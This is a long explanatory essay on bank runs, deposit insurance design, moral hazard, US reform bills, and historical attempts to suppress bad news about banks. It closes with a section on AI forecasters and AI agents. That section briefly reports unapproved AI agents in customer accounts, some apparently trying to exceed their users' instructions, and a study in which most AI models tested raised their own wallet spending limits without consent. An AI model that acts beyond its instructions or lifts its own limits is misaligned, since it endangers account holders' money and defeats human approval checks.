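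Banks' unrealized losses on securities have also grown again. They rose by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, to $486 billion, as the yield on ten-year government bonds climbed from 4.44 to 5.29 percent. They had reached $684 billion in the third quarter of 2023, according to the news site Protos in *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses*. A bank is most exposed to a run if it has large unrealized losses and also depends on uninsured depositors, and national totals don't show how many banks have both problems.

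## What does deposit insurance cost, and how much should it cover?

A fully insured depositor can ignore any forecast that the bank will fail, true or false, and has little reason to mind if the bank takes reckless risks. This is a form of moral hazard and the main drawback of deposit insurance. Much of the argument over the insured limit is about how serious it is.

### A bet with the insurer's money

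Suppose a bank has 100 to lend, 90 from insured depositors, who earn no interest, and 10 from its shareholders. The bank can make safe loans that return 104 for certain, or risky loans that return 125 half the time and 75 the other half. The risky loans are the worse investment, since they return 100 on average.

Shareholders keep whatever is left once the bank has repaid its depositors. Safe loans leave them 14. Risky loans leave them 35 or nothing, an average of 17.5, so they prefer the risky loans. When those loans fail, the insurance fund has to pay depositors the missing 15, an average loss of 7.5. The risky loans return 4 less in total than the safe ones on average, but shareholders still gain 3.5 because the fund bears the loss.

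Uninsured depositors who expected the gamble would not accept these terms. They would get back only 75 half the time, so they would want 105 the other half to average 90. That would leave shareholders 20 or nothing, an average of 10, and the bank would do better with safe loans. But this discourages the gamble only if depositors find out what the bank is doing while they can still respond.

The temptation grows as the shareholders' own stake shrinks:

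| Shareholders' stake | Owed to depositors | Shareholders' payoff, safe loans | Shareholders' average payoff, risky loans | Fund's average loss, risky loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 24 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 14 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| −6 | 106 | 0 | 9.5 | 15.5 |

The bank in the last row is already insolvent. If it makes safe loans, its shareholders get nothing and the fund loses 2. Gambling gives the shareholders their only chance of getting anything, and it raises the fund's average loss to 15.5.

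Regulators can counter this with capital rules. In the example, shareholders prefer safe loans once they have more than 17 of their own money at stake. The insurer could also charge 7.5 to a bank that makes the risky loans and nothing to one that doesn't, which would cut the shareholders' average payoff from gambling to 10. A flat premium would not affect the choice. But the insurer can charge by risk only if it knows which loans the bank has made.

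### What happened when governments insured deposits

In *Stealing Deposits* (2019), Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski tested for moral hazard in the early state schemes. They compared insured banks with nationally chartered banks, which faced the same local economy but could not join. When rising world crop prices gave farm banks a chance to expand during the First World War, insured banks took more risk than uninsured ones and drew deposits away from them. Uninsured depositors had been restraining their bankers, and insurance removed that restraint. The comparison isn't perfect, because bankers who wanted to take risks could choose a state charter, but the result fits Chung and Richardson's finding that mismanagement caused a slightly larger share of failures in insured states.

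The most expensive American example is the savings and loan crisis. Savings and loan associations took deposits and made long-term home loans at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, the associations had to pay depositors more than their old loans earned, and many became insolvent. Congress raised the insured limit from $40,000 to $100,000 in 1980 and, over the next two years, let the associations make riskier investments. Their insurer, a federal fund separate from the FDIC, could not afford to close all the insolvent ones, so regulators loosened the capital rules and let them stay open. These associations were then in the same position as the bank in the last row of the table, and insured depositors kept sending money to whichever paid the most interest.

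Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000), counted 1,043 failures between 1986 and 1995 and put the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. A national commission on the crisis estimated that dealing with the insolvent associations in 1983 would have cost only about $25 billion. Gambling accounts for only part of the difference, since property prices also collapsed in Texas and elsewhere. But without insurance, depositors would probably have run on many of these associations and closed them years earlier, losing some of their own savings.

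In *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (2002), Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache looked for the same effect in 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. Countries with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have a banking crisis, after allowing for economic conditions. The link was stronger where coverage was generous, where the government ran the scheme, and where legal institutions were weak. Countries with fragile banks may be more likely to adopt insurance in the first place. The two economists tried to allow for this, but this is hard to do convincingly with national data.

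Other studies are more favorable to deposit insurance. Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu (2014), in *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?*, followed about 4,100 publicly traded banks in 96 countries. Banks in countries with generous insurance were riskier in the years before the 2008 crisis and safer during it. The harm before the crisis outweighed the benefit during it, though good supervision reduced the harm. Reint Gropp and Jukka Vesala found in 2004 that explicit insurance reduced risk-taking at some smaller European banks. Their explanation is that when a government promises to protect only depositors, a bank's other lenders have a reason to watch the bank.

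These results are compatible, because insurance can encourage banks to take risks for years and then prevent panic when the losses arrive. Which effect is larger seems to depend a good deal on how well supervisors and other creditors restrain banks in the meantime.

### Who watches the bank?

A depositor's reason to investigate a bank depends on how much they could lose. Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing this year and uninsured depositors would lose a quarter of their money if it did. A household with $10,000 in the bank and no insurance expects to lose $50, so it won't spend long reading financial statements. A company with $10 million, of which the first $250,000 is insured, expects to lose about $49,000, which might justify hiring an analyst. With full insurance, neither has anything to gain from an accurate forecast.

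The argument for a limit is that it protects households, which would be poor at judging banks anyway, and leaves monitoring banks to depositors with enough at stake to do it properly. But large depositors often don't do it. At Silicon Valley Bank, the average account above the limit held more than $4 million, according to the FDIC, yet the bank's published financial statements showed large losses on its bonds for months before depositors ran. Many depositors before 1934 were just as slow to react.

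The FDIC distinguishes between depositors who monitor a bank continuously and depositors who discipline it by running. A run does great damage, but it also keeps a bank from hiding its problems any longer. Full insurance would nearly eliminate both monitoring and runs by depositors. Shareholders and bondholders could still lose money, but a bank with unlimited access to insured deposits would have less need to borrow from bondholders.

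If a forecaster discovered that a fully insured bank was gambling, few depositors would care. Insurance removes the harm that false alarms do, but it also removes most depositors' reason to heed accurate warnings. The forecast is still valuable, mainly to the insurer and the supervisors, who have to act on it before the losses grow.

After the savings and loan crisis, Congress tried to make regulators act sooner. The law that introduced the Least Cost Test also requires them to restrict a bank as its capital falls and normally to close it soon after its capital is nearly gone. The FDIC began charging riskier banks higher premiums in 1993, but for a decade starting in 1996 most banks paid nothing because the fund had reached its target. Accounting measures of capital can also be slow to show a problem. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized until shortly before it failed, because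 the rules let it leave most of its paper losses out of its capital calculation.

Examiners can respond to such a risk before it reduces a bank's capital, if they have the authority and the will. A 2026 rule may make this harder. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, narrowed the definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice". A practice must now generally cause or be likely to cause material harm to the bank's finances, or pose a material risk of loss to the insurance fund (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026, in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*). This could focus examiners on the dangers that matter most, but it could also give managers grounds to dispute an early warning when nobody can yet prove that harm is likely.

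Premiums may also fall. In June 2026, the FDIC proposed large cuts, citing the health of the fund (Sanneh 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*). The average premium affects moral hazard less than the difference between what reckless and careful banks pay.

### The FDIC's three options

In May 2023, after that spring's runs, the FDIC compared three ways of reforming coverage.

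**Limited coverage** would keep the present system, perhaps with a higher limit. The FDIC thought this would add little moral hazard but also do little to stop runs. The ten largest accounts at Silicon Valley Bank held a total of $13.3 billion. Even a tenfold increase in the limit, to $2.5 million, would have left those customers with nearly as much reason to run. American coverage is already generous, with a limit equal to 328 percent of national income per person in 2022, compared with an average of about 194 percent among members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities.

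**Unlimited coverage** would insure every domestic deposit. Of the 150 proposals that preceded the FDIC, 80 percent would have covered all or nearly all deposits. Unlimited coverage would come closest to making every forecast of a run false, and the FDIC considered it the clearest solution to runs. It would also increase risk-taking the most and could draw money from other investments, such as money market funds. To hold the legal minimum of 1.35 percent of insured deposits, the fund would have needed $240 billion instead of $136 billion at the end of 2022. Based on the figures for September 2026, it would need about $258 billion and has $163.5 billion.

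**Targeted coverage** would give business payment accounts much higher or unlimited protection and leave the limit on other deposits roughly where it is. The FDIC called this the most promising option. When a company loses access to its payroll account, its workers and suppliers suffer too, whereas investors' losses often don't harm others in this way. A business also can't easily split its payroll account among many banks, and running a business doesn't teach anyone to judge a bank's bond portfolio. Insuring these accounts would therefore reduce useful monitoring of banks less than insuring large investors would.

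The 100-depositor game suggests that targeted insurance can also remove the bad equilibrium without covering every depositor, as long as it brings the uninsured share below the tipping point.

It is hard to decide which accounts should qualify for higher insurance. The FDIC suggested identifying them by the owner's tax number and by whether they pay no interest, but individuals could get a business tax number, and banks could reward customers with loyalty points or cheaper loans instead of interest. Banks could also move money automatically between an account that pays interest and one with higher insurance, which might leave customers unsure what was covered.

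Frightened depositors might also move their money into better-insured accounts at the same bank. The FDIC saw some benefit in this, because the bank would keep the money and supervisors would get an early warning. Andolfatto and colleagues' proposal for priority accounts relies on the same idea.

The FDIC didn't choose a figure for targeted coverage. It calculated that $2.5 million would probably cover the payroll of many small and medium-sized firms, since a month's pay for 500 workers earning the median wage was about $2.4 million.

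### The bill for a $5 million limit

Congress has been considering a version of targeted coverage. In October 2025, Republican Senator Bill Hagerty and Democratic Senator Angela Alsobrooks proposed insuring up to $10 million in non-interest-bearing accounts at midsize banks, according to Brookings' *How does deposit insurance work*. Big banks called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem". On 25 March 2026, the senators introduced a narrower bill that would give the FDIC six months to decide whether to raise the limit for such accounts, to at most $5 million (Mueller, 2026, *Lawmakers introduce revamped bipartisan deposit insurance bill*).

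Supporters emphasize the harm to people who had no part in a bank's mistakes. Rice (2025) told a Senate committee about a payroll company whose accounts froze when Silicon Valley Bank failed, so that 8,100 small businesses could not pay their workers. A manufacturer in Lindsay, Oklahoma, reportedly lost $150,000 of payroll money when a small local bank failed in 2024. Supporters also argue that the present limit favours the biggest banks, which many customers expect the government to rescue. Harrison (2025) told the same committee that deposits in 2023 moved from smaller banks to the largest ones rather than leaving the banking system.

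Opponents reply that the change would help few people. The Financial Services Forum, a trade body for the largest banks, argues in *Deposit Insurance Expansion* (2025) that more than 99 percent of accounts are already fully covered, and that higher limits would raise costs for everyone and encourage banks to take risks. It blames bad management and supervision for Silicon Valley Bank's failure. French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, said much the same in November 2025, according to the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste's *Committee Hearing Should End Calls for Deposit Insurance Increase*. Jealous opposes the $5 million version in *A "Main Street" Bank Bill That Would Really Hurt Main Street*. He predicts that banks would recover the cost of higher premiums by lending less, with minority-owned businesses suffering most, but doesn't estimate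 how much lending would fall.

A bank's losses make it weak, and its uninsured deposits determine how fast it can collapse. Hill is right that more insurance would not have repaired Silicon Valley Bank's losses, but that doesn't answer the argument about runs. The 99 percent figure doesn't answer it either, because that figure counts accounts, and a few very large accounts can start a run.

It is harder to say whether $5 million is the right ceiling. That limit would fully cover the $4 million payment account of a typical large customer at Silicon Valley Bank, but would leave the very largest customers almost as exposed as before. Nobody knows how many deposits fall between $250,000 and $5 million, because banks don't report them in enough detail. Leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2025) complained to the FDIC about this lack of data in December. The bill's requirement that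 the FDIC study the question before choosing a limit is therefore one of its better features.

The bill would weaken the link between risk and price in one respect. For ten years, banks with up to $10 billion in assets would not have to pay more to offset the bill's effect on the insurance fund, according to ICBA (2026), the trade body for community banks. Larger banks would have to cover any shortfall, which helps explain who supports the bill and who opposes it.

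*Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) summarizes three related bills that House Republicans introduced in March. The bills would set up emergency guarantees for payment accounts, change how the insured limit rises with inflation, and require a study of coverage. An emergency guarantee would create less moral hazard than a permanent one, but, as with the systemic risk exception, depositors would not know in advance whether it would cover them.

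ICBA's 2026 summary lists the $5 million bill as pending in the Senate Banking Committee. The general limit was still $250,000 in September. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Senate may be receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and Elizabeth Warren, who supported the original $10 million proposal, is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee, according to Jones Walker's *Oversight Is Coming* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who rarely agrees with Warren, also supports a higher limit.

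### More coverage under the same limit

Congress made it easier for banks to offer more insurance through reciprocal deposit networks, without changing the limit. In such a network, a customer gives $10 million to one bank, which divides it into pieces of less than $250,000 and places them at about 40 other banks. Those banks send back equal amounts of their own customers' money. The customer deals with only one bank and is fully insured, and that bank has as much money to lend as before.

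Under the old law, regulators classed a bank's reciprocal deposits above a cap as brokered deposits, which they consider less stable and restrict at weaker banks. The cap was 20 percent of the bank's liabilities or $5 billion, whichever was less, according to *What does the new reciprocal deposit legislation in the Housing Act mean* from IntraFi, the company that pioneered these networks. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act raised the cap to 50 percent of the first $1 billion of liabilities, 40 percent of the next $9 billion, and 30 percent of the rest up to $96.3 billion, according to Holland & Knight's *Congress Passes 21st Century ROAD To Housing Act*.

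| Bank's total liabilities | Old cap | New cap |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $4.1 billion |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | $16.1 billion |
| $96.3 billion or more | $5 billion | $30 billion |

The act became law on 11 July 2026 without President Trump's signature, according to Cooley's *Key Financial Services Provisions in the ROAD to Housing Act*. The FDIC's rule implementing the new caps took effect on 1 September, according to Davis Polk's *FDIC issues Interim Final Rule on reciprocal deposits*. The caps attracted far less opposition than the $5 million limit. An earlier stand-alone version passed the House 405 to 0, according to the National Law Review's *Reciprocal Deposits, the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*.

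But the networks create moral hazard much as a higher limit does. A customer whose money is spread over 40 banks, all of it insured, has no reason to investigate any of them. The FDIC's *Interim Final Rule on Reciprocal Deposits* (2026) also extends the more favourable treatment to well-capitalized banks with a supervisory rating of 3, on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst. Examiners already have some concerns about these banks. The networks protect only customers who sign up before their bank fails, though many more signed up after Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

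As of 4 September 2026, a consortium of community banks planned to offer private insurance for deposits above the federal limit, according to *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?* (Wack, 2026). Sceptics pointed to the uneven record of earlier attempts. In March 1985, the failure of one savings institution exhausted a private insurance fund in Ohio. Depositors ran on other institutions that the fund insured, and the governor temporarily closed about 70 of them.

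In 2023, the FDIC doubted that private insurers could do much to prevent runs. They would need enough money to cover the failure of one very large bank or many small ones at once, and at least one such insurer stopped offering coverage during the 2008 crisis. The banks most eager to join would often be those most likely to fail. Still, a Massachusetts fund has long insured its member banks' deposits above the federal limit. At the end of 2022, it held $487 million, about 1.7 percent of the $28.6 billion it insured. That was higher than the FDIC's 1.27 percent, but unlike the FDIC, the fund can't borrow from the Treasury.

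## What happens when authorities control the gloomy forecast instead?

Long before the United States had federal deposit insurance, authorities tried to prevent bank runs by controlling bad news about banks. States made it a crime to spread false rumours, associations of banks stopped publishing their members' accounts during panics, and later a federal agency tried to keep its borrowers' names secret. These measures don't change a depositor's reasons to run, so they work only if depositors don't hear the bad news or don't believe it.

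Even well-enforced controls on a gloomy forecast may not stop a bank run. The forecast may also leak, depositors may take silence as a bad sign, and some may miss a warning they needed.

### Laws against false rumours

In September 2010, California's bank regulator warned that it would act against people who spread rumours about banks, according to the law blog post *Don't Talk Trash About A California Bank* (2010). At the time, knowingly spreading an untrue statement that damaged a bank's financial standing was punishable under state law by up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. A similar Florida law dates from 1915, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Punishment for making derogatory statements concerning banks and building and loan associations*. The Iowa Legislature's *False statements concerning state banks* (2018) covers falsehoods that may provoke "a general withdrawal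 of deposits". Texas made lies about the finances of savings banks a felony as recently as 2013, according to Public.Law's *Criminal Slander or Libel*.

A Pennsylvania law once threatened people who spread alarm about banks with up to five years' hard labour. Time quoted it in a report on Frank Knox, the Republican candidate for vice president, who had told voters during the 1936 campaign that no savings account was safe. No panic followed; by then most savers had federal insurance and could ignore him.

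The main weakness of these laws is that they generally cover only false statements. New York's law applies to statements that are "untrue in fact" and made wilfully and knowingly (New York State Senate, *False statements or rumors as to banking institutions*, 2014). A forecast that a bank will fail is hard to fit into this definition because nobody can yet say whether it is true. If the forecast causes a run, the bank may have closed by the time of the trial, and the speaker can cite the closure as proof of having been right, as Merton described.

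Laws against false rumours about banks leave accurate bad news legal, and the historical evidence suggests that accurate news matters more. Correia and colleagues found few national banks that failed after a false rumour, so even perfect enforcement would have saved very few. Florida's law was 15 years old when the runs of the early 1930s began, and Iowa had one by 1931, but both states still had to close their banks in the panic of 1933.

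Free speech is another obstacle. A California appeals court held the state's bank-rumour law unconstitutional in *Summit Bank v. Rogers* (2012), a case about a man who had criticized a bank on Craigslist.

### Hiding every bank's accounts

Authorities can withhold their own information more easily than they can silence everyone else. American clearing houses, the associations through which a city's banks settled the cheques they owed each other, withheld information in several panics before 1914. New York's clearing house normally published each member's accounts every week. During a panic, it published only its members' combined figures, so depositors could no longer pick out the weakest bank.

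The economists Gary Gorton and Ellis Tallman describe this practice in *Fighting Financial Crises* (2018) and think modern authorities should learn from it. In a review of the book, Dighe lists suppressing information about individual banks and lending heavily to banks in need among their principles for fighting a crisis.

The clearing houses did both at once, so it is hard to tell how much the secrecy achieved. They lent to troubled members by issuing certificates that banks could use instead of cash to pay each other, and all the members shared the risk of loss. In a critique of an earlier paper by Gorton and Tallman, the Cato Institute adds that clearing houses never rescued insolvent banks and carefully checked that a bank was solvent before lending to it. So although depositors could see only the combined figures, they knew that rival bankers had inspected the books and risked their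 own money. Even with this support, New York's banks had to restrict cash withdrawals in 1873, 1893 and 1907.

A later episode in New York State makes it easier to separate the effects of secrecy from those of lending. When banks reopened after the national holiday of March 1933, the state regulator thought depositors were still "panic-stricken". It stopped collecting and publishing the accounts of state-chartered banks until 1935. Nationally chartered banks, often in the same towns, had to go on publishing theirs in local newspapers.

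Anderson and Copeland (2020), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, compared deposits at the two kinds of bank. Their sample began with 771 banks in June 1931 and excluded New York City, Albany and Buffalo, where banks were larger and had different customers. Total deposits at both kinds fell at similar rates until the end of 1932.

| Period | Accounts of state-chartered banks | Federal deposit insurance | Deposits at state-chartered banks, relative to national banks |
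|---|---|---|---|
| 1933, after the bank holiday | Secret | No | 3.4 to 4.4% higher |
| 1934 | Secret | Yes | No statistically significant difference |

The gain in 1933 was similar for state banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System and those that didn't, so access to Federal Reserve loans probably doesn't explain it. Anderson and Copeland found no comparable gap in neighbouring New Jersey, where the state regulator didn't practise such secrecy. They conclude that secrecy kept money in the banks in 1933 but stopped mattering once most depositors were insured and had no reason to read the accounts.

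This study compares the two remedies more directly than any other, but it measures deposits, not runs or failures. Some of the gap may also reflect people moving their money from national banks to nearby state banks. If secrecy raised deposits at state banks by 2 percent and lowered them at national banks by 2 percent, the gap would be about 4 percent even though the banking system as a whole had gained no deposits.

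Secrecy can reassure depositors only if the average hidden bank is good enough. The weakest bank in Correia and colleagues' example will end up with 84 to pay the 90 it owes even if nobody runs, so its depositors will lose about 6.7 percent. If one hidden bank in three is this weak and the rest are sound, a depositor who stays loses 2.2 percent on average, which is a good reason to leave. If only one in 30 is this weak, the expected loss is 0.2 percent, which hardly justifies the trouble of moving.

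New York's regulator had an advantage because officials had just kept many of the weakest banks shut after the holiday. Without that screening, secrecy might have frightened people away from sound banks too. Secrecy can also harm the strongest bank in the example, whose depositors would otherwise know that they couldn't lose anything in a run.

### When the names leak

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation began lending to banks in February 1932 and promised them confidentiality. On 22 August, newspapers published a partial list of borrowers that the clerk of the House of Representatives had released. More lists followed, and in January 1933 the House made the agency's earlier loans public.

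The lists were partial, so the banks that were publicly named can be compared with those left off. Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, found that depositors withdrew more from the named banks. An earlier version, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), adds that the damage to the first banks named faded after later lists named others. Perhaps depositors cared less about the loan itself than about whether their bank looked worse than its neighbours.

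The leak also changed which banks asked for help. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019) found in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities* that only weaker banks with fewer liquid assets continued to use the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. Stronger banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve, which still kept its borrowers' names secret. A loan from the Corporation therefore became better evidence that a bank was in trouble, and depositors had more reason to run from any bank named as a borrower. Some banks that needed money may have avoided asking for it.

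Anbil concludes that an emergency lender should never reveal its borrowers. That promise would be hard to keep, since legislators and voters have a fair claim to know who receives public money. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve publishes the name of each bank that borrows from its regular emergency lending facility, about two years after the loan. By then the news is usually too old to start a run, but people can still use it to check whether the lending was sensible.

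When authorities try to prevent a run by keeping a bank's trouble secret, a leak can start one within hours. On the evening of 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Long queues formed outside its branches the next morning. British deposit insurance then covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90 percent of the next £33,000, so most people with substantial savings would have lost some of their money if the bank had failed. Officials said the bank was solvent, but the queues continued. On 17 September, the government guaranteed all of the bank's existing deposits, a measure that works better as more people learn about it, and the queues soon disappeared.

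### When silence gives the answer away

Authorities can also fail without a leak if depositors draw conclusions from what officials leave out. Chakravarty, Choo and colleagues (2021), in *Should regulators always be transparent?*, tested disclosure in a laboratory experiment with 304 students. The information was true and mattered to the depositors, unlike the random forecasts that Arifovic and Jiang used.

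Each bank had two depositors with 400 units each. If both withdrew early, they got 200 each. If only one did, that person got 400 and the other got nothing. If both waited, each received the bank's long-term return, which was equally likely to be any of 11 amounts, from 0 to 500 when the outlook was weak and from 300 to 800 when it was strong. Everyone knew the outlook, but only some groups learned the exact return before deciding.

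| Outlook | Share withdrawing, return hidden | Low return revealed | Middling return revealed | High return revealed | Average when revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 97% | 86% | 38% | About 78% |
| Strong | 30% | 77% | 31% | 14% | About 34% |

(The last column gives each of the 11 returns equal weight.)

When people knew only that the outlook was weak, nearly all of them withdrew, so disclosure could do little harm and saved many of the better banks. When the outlook was strong, secrecy helped because people who would have run from a poor bank treated it as an average one. Secrecy's benefit under the strong outlook was about 4 percentage points, compared with 17 for disclosure under the weak one. Authorities are usually tempted to hide information when the public is frightened, which is closer to the weak outlook.

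The experiment also made secrecy look safer than it might be in practice. With a strong outlook, even the worst bank paid each depositor 300 if both waited, compared with 200 if both ran. Hiding the return therefore never kept the two depositors in a bank when both would have earned more by withdrawing together, but regulators can't count on that with real banks.

Chakravarty and colleagues studied only regulators committed to disclosing everything or nothing, because depositors can draw conclusions from silence if the regulator chooses when to speak. Suppose, using their numbers, that the outlook is strong and the regulator publishes only returns of 550 or more. A depositor who hears nothing knows that the return is between 300 and 500, or 400 on average, and so gains nothing by waiting even if the other depositor is certain to wait. If the banks returning 450 and 500 then publish their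 own accounts to escape suspicion, the average for the silent banks drops to 350, and a depositor does better to withdraw than to wait, whatever the other depositor does.

An authority that suddenly refused to discuss a single bank would cause the alarm it hoped to prevent, and so would an AI system that answered questions about every bank except one. The clearing houses and New York's regulator avoided this problem by withholding the accounts of a whole group of banks at once.

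Lowering expectations before bad news may work a little better than silence. In the experiment, a return of 450 was good news when people had expected 250 and bad news when they had expected 550. On average, participants put the chance that the other person would withdraw at 28 percent after the good news and 42 percent after the bad news. Their own withdrawal rates were 32 and 44 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Officials who prepare the public for something worse may therefore reduce people's fear that others will withdraw without necessarily reducing withdrawals.

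Authorities can also add good news. In an ordinary run, people can see the queue but not the customers who stayed at home. An experiment at the University of Valencia let those customers make themselves visible. Each bank had three students and a computer that always withdrew. They acted one after another without being sure of their place in line. A student who left their money in the bank earned 125 if the other two students did the same, and 70 otherwise. The first three to withdraw got 100 each. A student who left their money in could pay 10 to announce it to those who came later.

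In theory, the option to announce should prevent every run without anyone using it. If the first two students stay and announce it, the third will know that staying pays best. The second can therefore safely stay after seeing the first's announcement, and the first can foresee this. If everyone reasons this way, they all expect the others to stay, and nobody needs to pay for an announcement.

The 150 students didn't behave this way. Having the option to pay for announcements made no clear difference to withdrawals, but many students used it. Seeing one announcement had little effect, whereas seeing at least two lowered the chance of withdrawing by 20 to 23 percentage points in the situations where it had a clear effect. Runs were only slightly less common in the version with announcements, and the students who paid for them did not earn back the cost on average.

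In 2023, other banks made a much larger announcement of this kind by publicly depositing money with First Republic, yet the bank still failed. Showing depositors that others have stayed can ease their fear of a run, but it doesn't repair the bank's losses, and First Republic's uninsured depositors had reason to worry about both.

### Warnings about IndyMac and BankAtlantic

Controlling a gloomy forecast does the most harm when the forecast is right. On 26 June 2008, Charles Schumer, a Democratic senator from New York, released letters he had written to regulators about IndyMac, the California lender that failed two months before Washington Mutual. He wrote that the bank's deterioration posed serious risks to taxpayers and borrowers, and that regulators might not be ready to prevent its collapse. Customers withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days.

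The Office of Thrift Supervision, IndyMac's regulator, closed the bank on 11 July and said the immediate cause was the run that followed Schumer's letter. The agency's director, John Reich, conceded that the bank was already in distress but objected to interference in the regulatory process. Schumer replied that the agency should have stopped IndyMac's loose lending years earlier.

The numbers support Schumer on the underlying cause. Depositors withdrew $1.3 billion, about 7 percent of the bank's $19 billion in deposits and slightly below the level that Correia and colleagues use to define a large outflow. The Treasury's inspector general reviewed the failure in 2009 and put the cost to the insurance fund at about $10.7 billion. A run that size could not plausibly have caused so large a loss. The inspector general blamed the bank's risky mortgage business and concluded that the run affected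 only the timing of the failure. By Biggs's test, then, the letter changed the date of the failure and probably little else.

The regulator had also been hiding bad news about IndyMac. In May 2008, one of its senior officials let the bank count $18 million from its parent company as if the money had arrived by the end of March. Without that money, IndyMac would have had to report that it was no longer well capitalized.

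If Schumer had kept his letters private, supervisors would have known just as much, since they could already see the bank's books, but depositors would have missed a useful warning. About 10,000 depositors had more than the insured limit, then $100,000, and the FDIC at first repaid only half of the excess. A customer with $200,000 who took the warning seriously and moved half of it could have saved up to $50,000.

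On the Monday after IndyMac closed, Richard Bove, an analyst at the brokerage firm Ladenburg Thalmann, published a report called *Who Is Next?* that ranked banks by the state of their loans. BankAtlantic, in Florida, was one of the weakest on his list. The bank said it was well capitalized and sued Bove and his employer for defamation. Ladenburg settled. The case against Bove ended in 2010 without a judgment against him, but he said defending himself had cost about $800,000.

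BankAtlantic lost money for several years but never failed, and a larger bank, BB&T, bought it in 2012. The ranking would have been wrong as a prediction of failure, so the bank had some reason to resent its place on the list. But Bove was right that its loans were in bad shape, and any analyst who gives depositors useful warnings will sometimes name a weak bank that survives. If a correct warning earns an analyst little and a disputed one can cost $800,000, many will keep their rankings to themselves, though nobody has measured how many warnings went unpublished after the lawsuit.

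### Secrecy until a guarantee is ready

Controlling the forecast is the better remedy when there is no time or money for a credible guarantee. In New York, secrecy seems to have helped during the nine months before federal insurance began, and it cost the state almost nothing. The clearing houses had no taxpayer backing and could pledge only their members' money. A state insurance fund that everyone knew was nearly empty might have done better to close its insolvent banks and keep the other banks' accounts private for a while.

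The same episodes suggest some conditions for a blackout. Someone trustworthy should first remove the banks that are beyond saving, and the blackout should then cover all the others, so that it reveals nothing about any one of them. It should also be short, because lasting secrecy prevents depositors from monitoring their banks. Insurance removes depositors' reason to monitor, but it also creates an insurer that has a reason to do so because it has to pay for failures. Supervisors should keep collecting the figures they withhold from the public, which New York's regulator did not do.

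Keeping emergency borrowers' names confidential is easier to justify as a permanent policy because it encourages banks to ask for help early and can work alongside insurance.

Anderson and Copeland argue that regulators should still be ready to suppress information about individual banks in a crisis, since about 40 percent of American deposits were uninsured when they wrote. But the state banks' figures were never completely secret in 1933, because Rand McNally went on printing them in a directory that it sold to bankers by subscription. Suppressing the figures worked partly because the local households that kept their savings in these banks didn't read the directory. The companies and investment funds that can start a run today can buy similar information, and they can watch the bank's share price for free.

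## How could an influential AI forecaster cause the run it predicts, and can its answers be designed not to?

Depositors who would never read a bank's accounts can now ask an AI system to do it, and some let the system move their money. An AI system could help cause a run by telling many people that their bank is in danger or by withdrawing their deposits for them. The evidence is mostly models, simulations and officials' warnings, plus a few relevant events.

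### Events and warnings

In May 2023, social media users shared AI-generated reports of an explosion near the Pentagon, along with a doctored photograph of smoke. Dow futures dropped briefly before officials confirmed there had been no explosion, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). Share prices can recover within minutes of a denial, but a bank that has sold assets at a loss to pay frightened depositors can't undo the sale when the rumour turns out to be false.

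In October 2026, several large American banks restricted the AI agents that customers use to manage their money. These are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as logging in to an account and making a transfer. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, and that Bank of America is limiting their access until it is clear who is liable for the payments they authorize. JPMorgan Chase said it would block them because thousands of "rogue agents" might appear. *Nightmare Scenario* (2026), from the partisan outlet RedState, relays an Axios report that banks had found unapproved agents inside customers' accounts, and that some of these agents had apparently tried to go beyond their users' instructions. The report did not show that agents had drained any accounts.

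Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that an AI company could compensate one victim but would go bankrupt if its agents emptied millions of accounts. Private deposit insurers can also go bankrupt when too many claims arrive at once. Federal deposit insurance wouldn't help the account holders either, because it covers bank failures, not unauthorized transfers.

Banks also fear that agents will do what customers want and find them higher interest rates. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that AI assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3 to 5 percent. The average American checking account pays 0.1 percent. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3 percent on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings.

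Depositors in such an outflow would be looking for interest rather than fleeing a failure, so it would not be a bank run. Deposit insurance does nothing to prevent it. But it could make banks more vulnerable to runs. A bank in Silicon Valley Bank's position needs depositors who accept low interest, and agents that compare rates every day would leave it with fewer of them.

In a speech in Milan, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who testified about Silicon Valley Bank's failure, warned that AI agents could react at once to differences in interest rates or to warning signs, and withdraw deposits faster than banks could manage their cash, according to BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten*. He wants a person to approve each transaction. Limits built into the agents may not be enough, since researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of the ten AI models they tested could raise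 their own spending limits on a digital wallet without anyone's consent.

### Models and simulations

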